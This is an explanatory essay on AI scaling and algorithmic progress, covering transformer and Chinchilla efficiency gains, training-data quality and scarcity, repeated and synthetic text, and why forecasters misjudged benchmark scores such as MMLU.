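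The gap between LSTMs and transformers grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they found a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better split between parameters and text a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor of about 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

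These figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also cover more than the period since GPT-3. Developers had already switched to transformers by 2020, so the other published methods would have improved on GPT-3's efficiency only about tenfold by 2023.

When a method works better at scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the method and scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Suppose a developer adopts the design and increases compute 100,000-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations. Measuring the design's benefit before the increase gives a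 factor of 1.1, while measuring it afterwards gives 4, even though the final model is the same.

### Better text and better use of compute

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training text, which may have mattered more than changes to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained small models using public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, compared with the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

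This is some of the most direct evidence about common sense, because four of the ten tests are the ones on which earlier forecasts of commonsense scores failed. It suggests that choosing better web pages raised such scores more than redesigning the model did. But filtering may partly select pages that resemble the tests. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and parliamentary debates, scored worse than those trained on the much smaller 2019 collection, probably because those subjects rarely come up in the questions. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

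In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish, another leader of the 2020 scaling study, said much the same, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes post-training. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so these much more capable Claude models used less than three times as much compute.

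That is strong evidence against the idea that only scale matters, at least for a single training run. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. If they are right, a company that stopped buying computers would soon improve its methods more slowly as well.

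### What believers and doubters expected

The belief in scale is older than the scaling laws for language models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the long run. Chess and Go programs that relied on search and learning had overtaken programs built on researchers' own understanding of the game. Gwern made a related argument about language models. In a passage that nost quotes, Gwern recalls finding the case for learning intelligence from prediction logically sound but unconvincing, because such learning might have required more text than exists. GPT-3 suggested that a feasible amount would be enough.

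Sutton's argument has held up well. He singled out two methods, search and learning, and training a model by reward to reason at length uses both. Gwern was right that a simple objective and a lot of text would take models much further than most researchers expected, but the later gains did not come only from pretraining. Even Ilya Sutskever, a leading advocate of scaling, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

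In August 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3's everyday knowledge after giving it short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. Marcus and Davis argued that more data would make such a system more fluent but not trustworthy.

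Single examples like these are hard to interpret, because a story that dwells on a suspicious drink may well be a murder mystery. Many such errors also disappeared quickly. Patel (2023) notes in *Will scaling work?* that the psychologist Steven Pinker published examples of ChatGPT failing at common sense, and a month later GPT-4 got them right. Marcus and Davis's doubt about trustworthiness has held up better, because leading models in 2026 still fail some very easy questions on repeated tries.

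In 2021 nost predicted that larger models such as GPT-4 would keep making the same absurd mistakes as GPT-3, only a little less often. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, for example, Dumbledore is killed and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. Scale, nost argued, mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, because training reduces a model's worst errors first and so makes even a tiny model passable at almost everything.

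This was perceptive about consistency. The models that took Humanity's First Exam differed far more in how many questions they got right on every attempt than in how many they got right at least once. But most also expected models to stay weak at abstract reasoning and to achieve little with it, which was wrong. By 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though not through larger models alone.

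Patel's 2023 essay is a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper reliably would need 10³⁵ operations and 100,000 times as much good text as exists. He dismisses MMLU as a test of memory, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. He also says nobody has shown that reward-based training increases a model's underlying abilities. The believer replies that once a model gets a hard problem right one time in a hundred, developers can reward that success to make it more common. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level AI by 2040.

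The believer was right about reward-based training wherever a program can check the answer. Mathematics is the clearest case, and it was a major reason for Patel's change of mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

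That argument concerns well-defined problems, and success on them does not automatically transfer to common sense. No program can check whether an answer fits what people take for granted at a dinner party. Patel also retains some earlier doubts. *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026), published in June, argues that models have made little clear progress in learning from less data and have mainly trained on more and better data. A child needs far fewer words than any of these models to learn that dropped glasses break. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a follow-up to the November essay, still holds that models lack basic learning abilities.

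### How much text is left

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on about 216 trillion tokens. That would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 340 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the total stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for the value of repeating it, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 10-trillion-parameter model would use over two thirds of the central estimate, and a model ten times larger would need about twice the top of the range.

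Smaller models can run into the same limit. Developers often train a model on far more text than is optimal for its size, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han estimate that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount. At that ratio, which is about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model with only 150 billion parameters would use all 300 trillion tokens.

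A larger model can't fully make up for missing text. Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI* summarises Patel as arguing that even infinitely many parameters would make training only slightly more data-efficient. The Chinchilla formula implies a larger saving. To match the loss of the 10-trillion-parameter model, an infinitely large model would need about 67 trillion tokens with the original constants, or 22 trillion with the corrected ones. But nobody can build an infinitely large model, and the first part of that saving would take far fewer extra parameters than the rest.

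By the formula's rough estimate, going from Llama 3.1 405B to the 10-trillion-parameter model would lower the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 nats, only a little more than the estimated difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Under the quantization model, the extra text could still let a model learn up to seven times as many pieces of knowledge, nearly all of them rare. Most would be obscure facts, but some might be unstated everyday knowledge, if the new text contains hints of it.

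### What repeated and synthetic text can add

The simplest way to stretch the supply of text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but that by about 40 passes, further repetition was worthless. Repetition helps a model learn facts that appear rarely in the text, but it can't add a birthday that nobody wrote down. If writers consistently leave common-sense knowledge unstated, repetition does little to teach it, although a model may pick up some hints it missed on the first pass.

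Synthetic text, written by a model, can restate a fact in forty ways, which makes the fact easier to use, as the experiments with invented biographies showed. It can also pass on what a larger model has learned. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. But synthetic text can't reliably supply arbitrary facts that are missing from both the writing model and its sources. If neither contains the year a museum opened, any year the model supplies is a guess, and training on the guess teaches a falsehood.

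Synthetic text can help more with common sense, because much of common sense follows from what a model has already learned. A model that has learned roughly how heavy things are could write millions of comparisons that no person would bother to make, filling part of the gap left by reporting bias. These comparisons are harder to check than proofs, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof, but only people or evidence from the world can show that a plausible sentence about daily life is false. One group of researchers discarded most of the questions that models had drafted for *Global PIQA*. A model trained on those drafts would have learned many of their mistakes. Simulations and video could provide some checks on physical common sense, but would be less useful for customs and manners.

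It is still unclear how far synthetic text can extend the supply. Patel and Han did not test this, and they note that pretraining progress could stall if synthetic text works poorly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it. That conclusion is about automating work, where a developer can often tell whether a task succeeded.

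### How forecasters misjudged MMLU

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for 73 experienced forecasters to predict the best score on MMLU in future years. On average, they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast 15 months early.

The forecasters expected a rise of about six points in a year. Chinchilla gained 7.6 points over Gopher with almost no extra compute, mainly because DeepMind had found a better split between parameters and text. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the trend in compute budgets. The forecast for a set of competition mathematics problems was further off. It was 12.7% for June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3% that month, after extra training on scientific text and with a vote among many attempted answers. The forecast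 that commonsense tests would need over 100 trillion parameters failed for a similar reason, because it varied only the size of the model.

A forecast based on compute alone would have been too low for Chinchilla but too high for Google's Gemini Ultra. In Patel's 2023 debate, the sceptic points out that Gemini Ultra used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored about the same on MMLU. The believer blames Google's weaker methods. Both models were also getting close to the maximum score.
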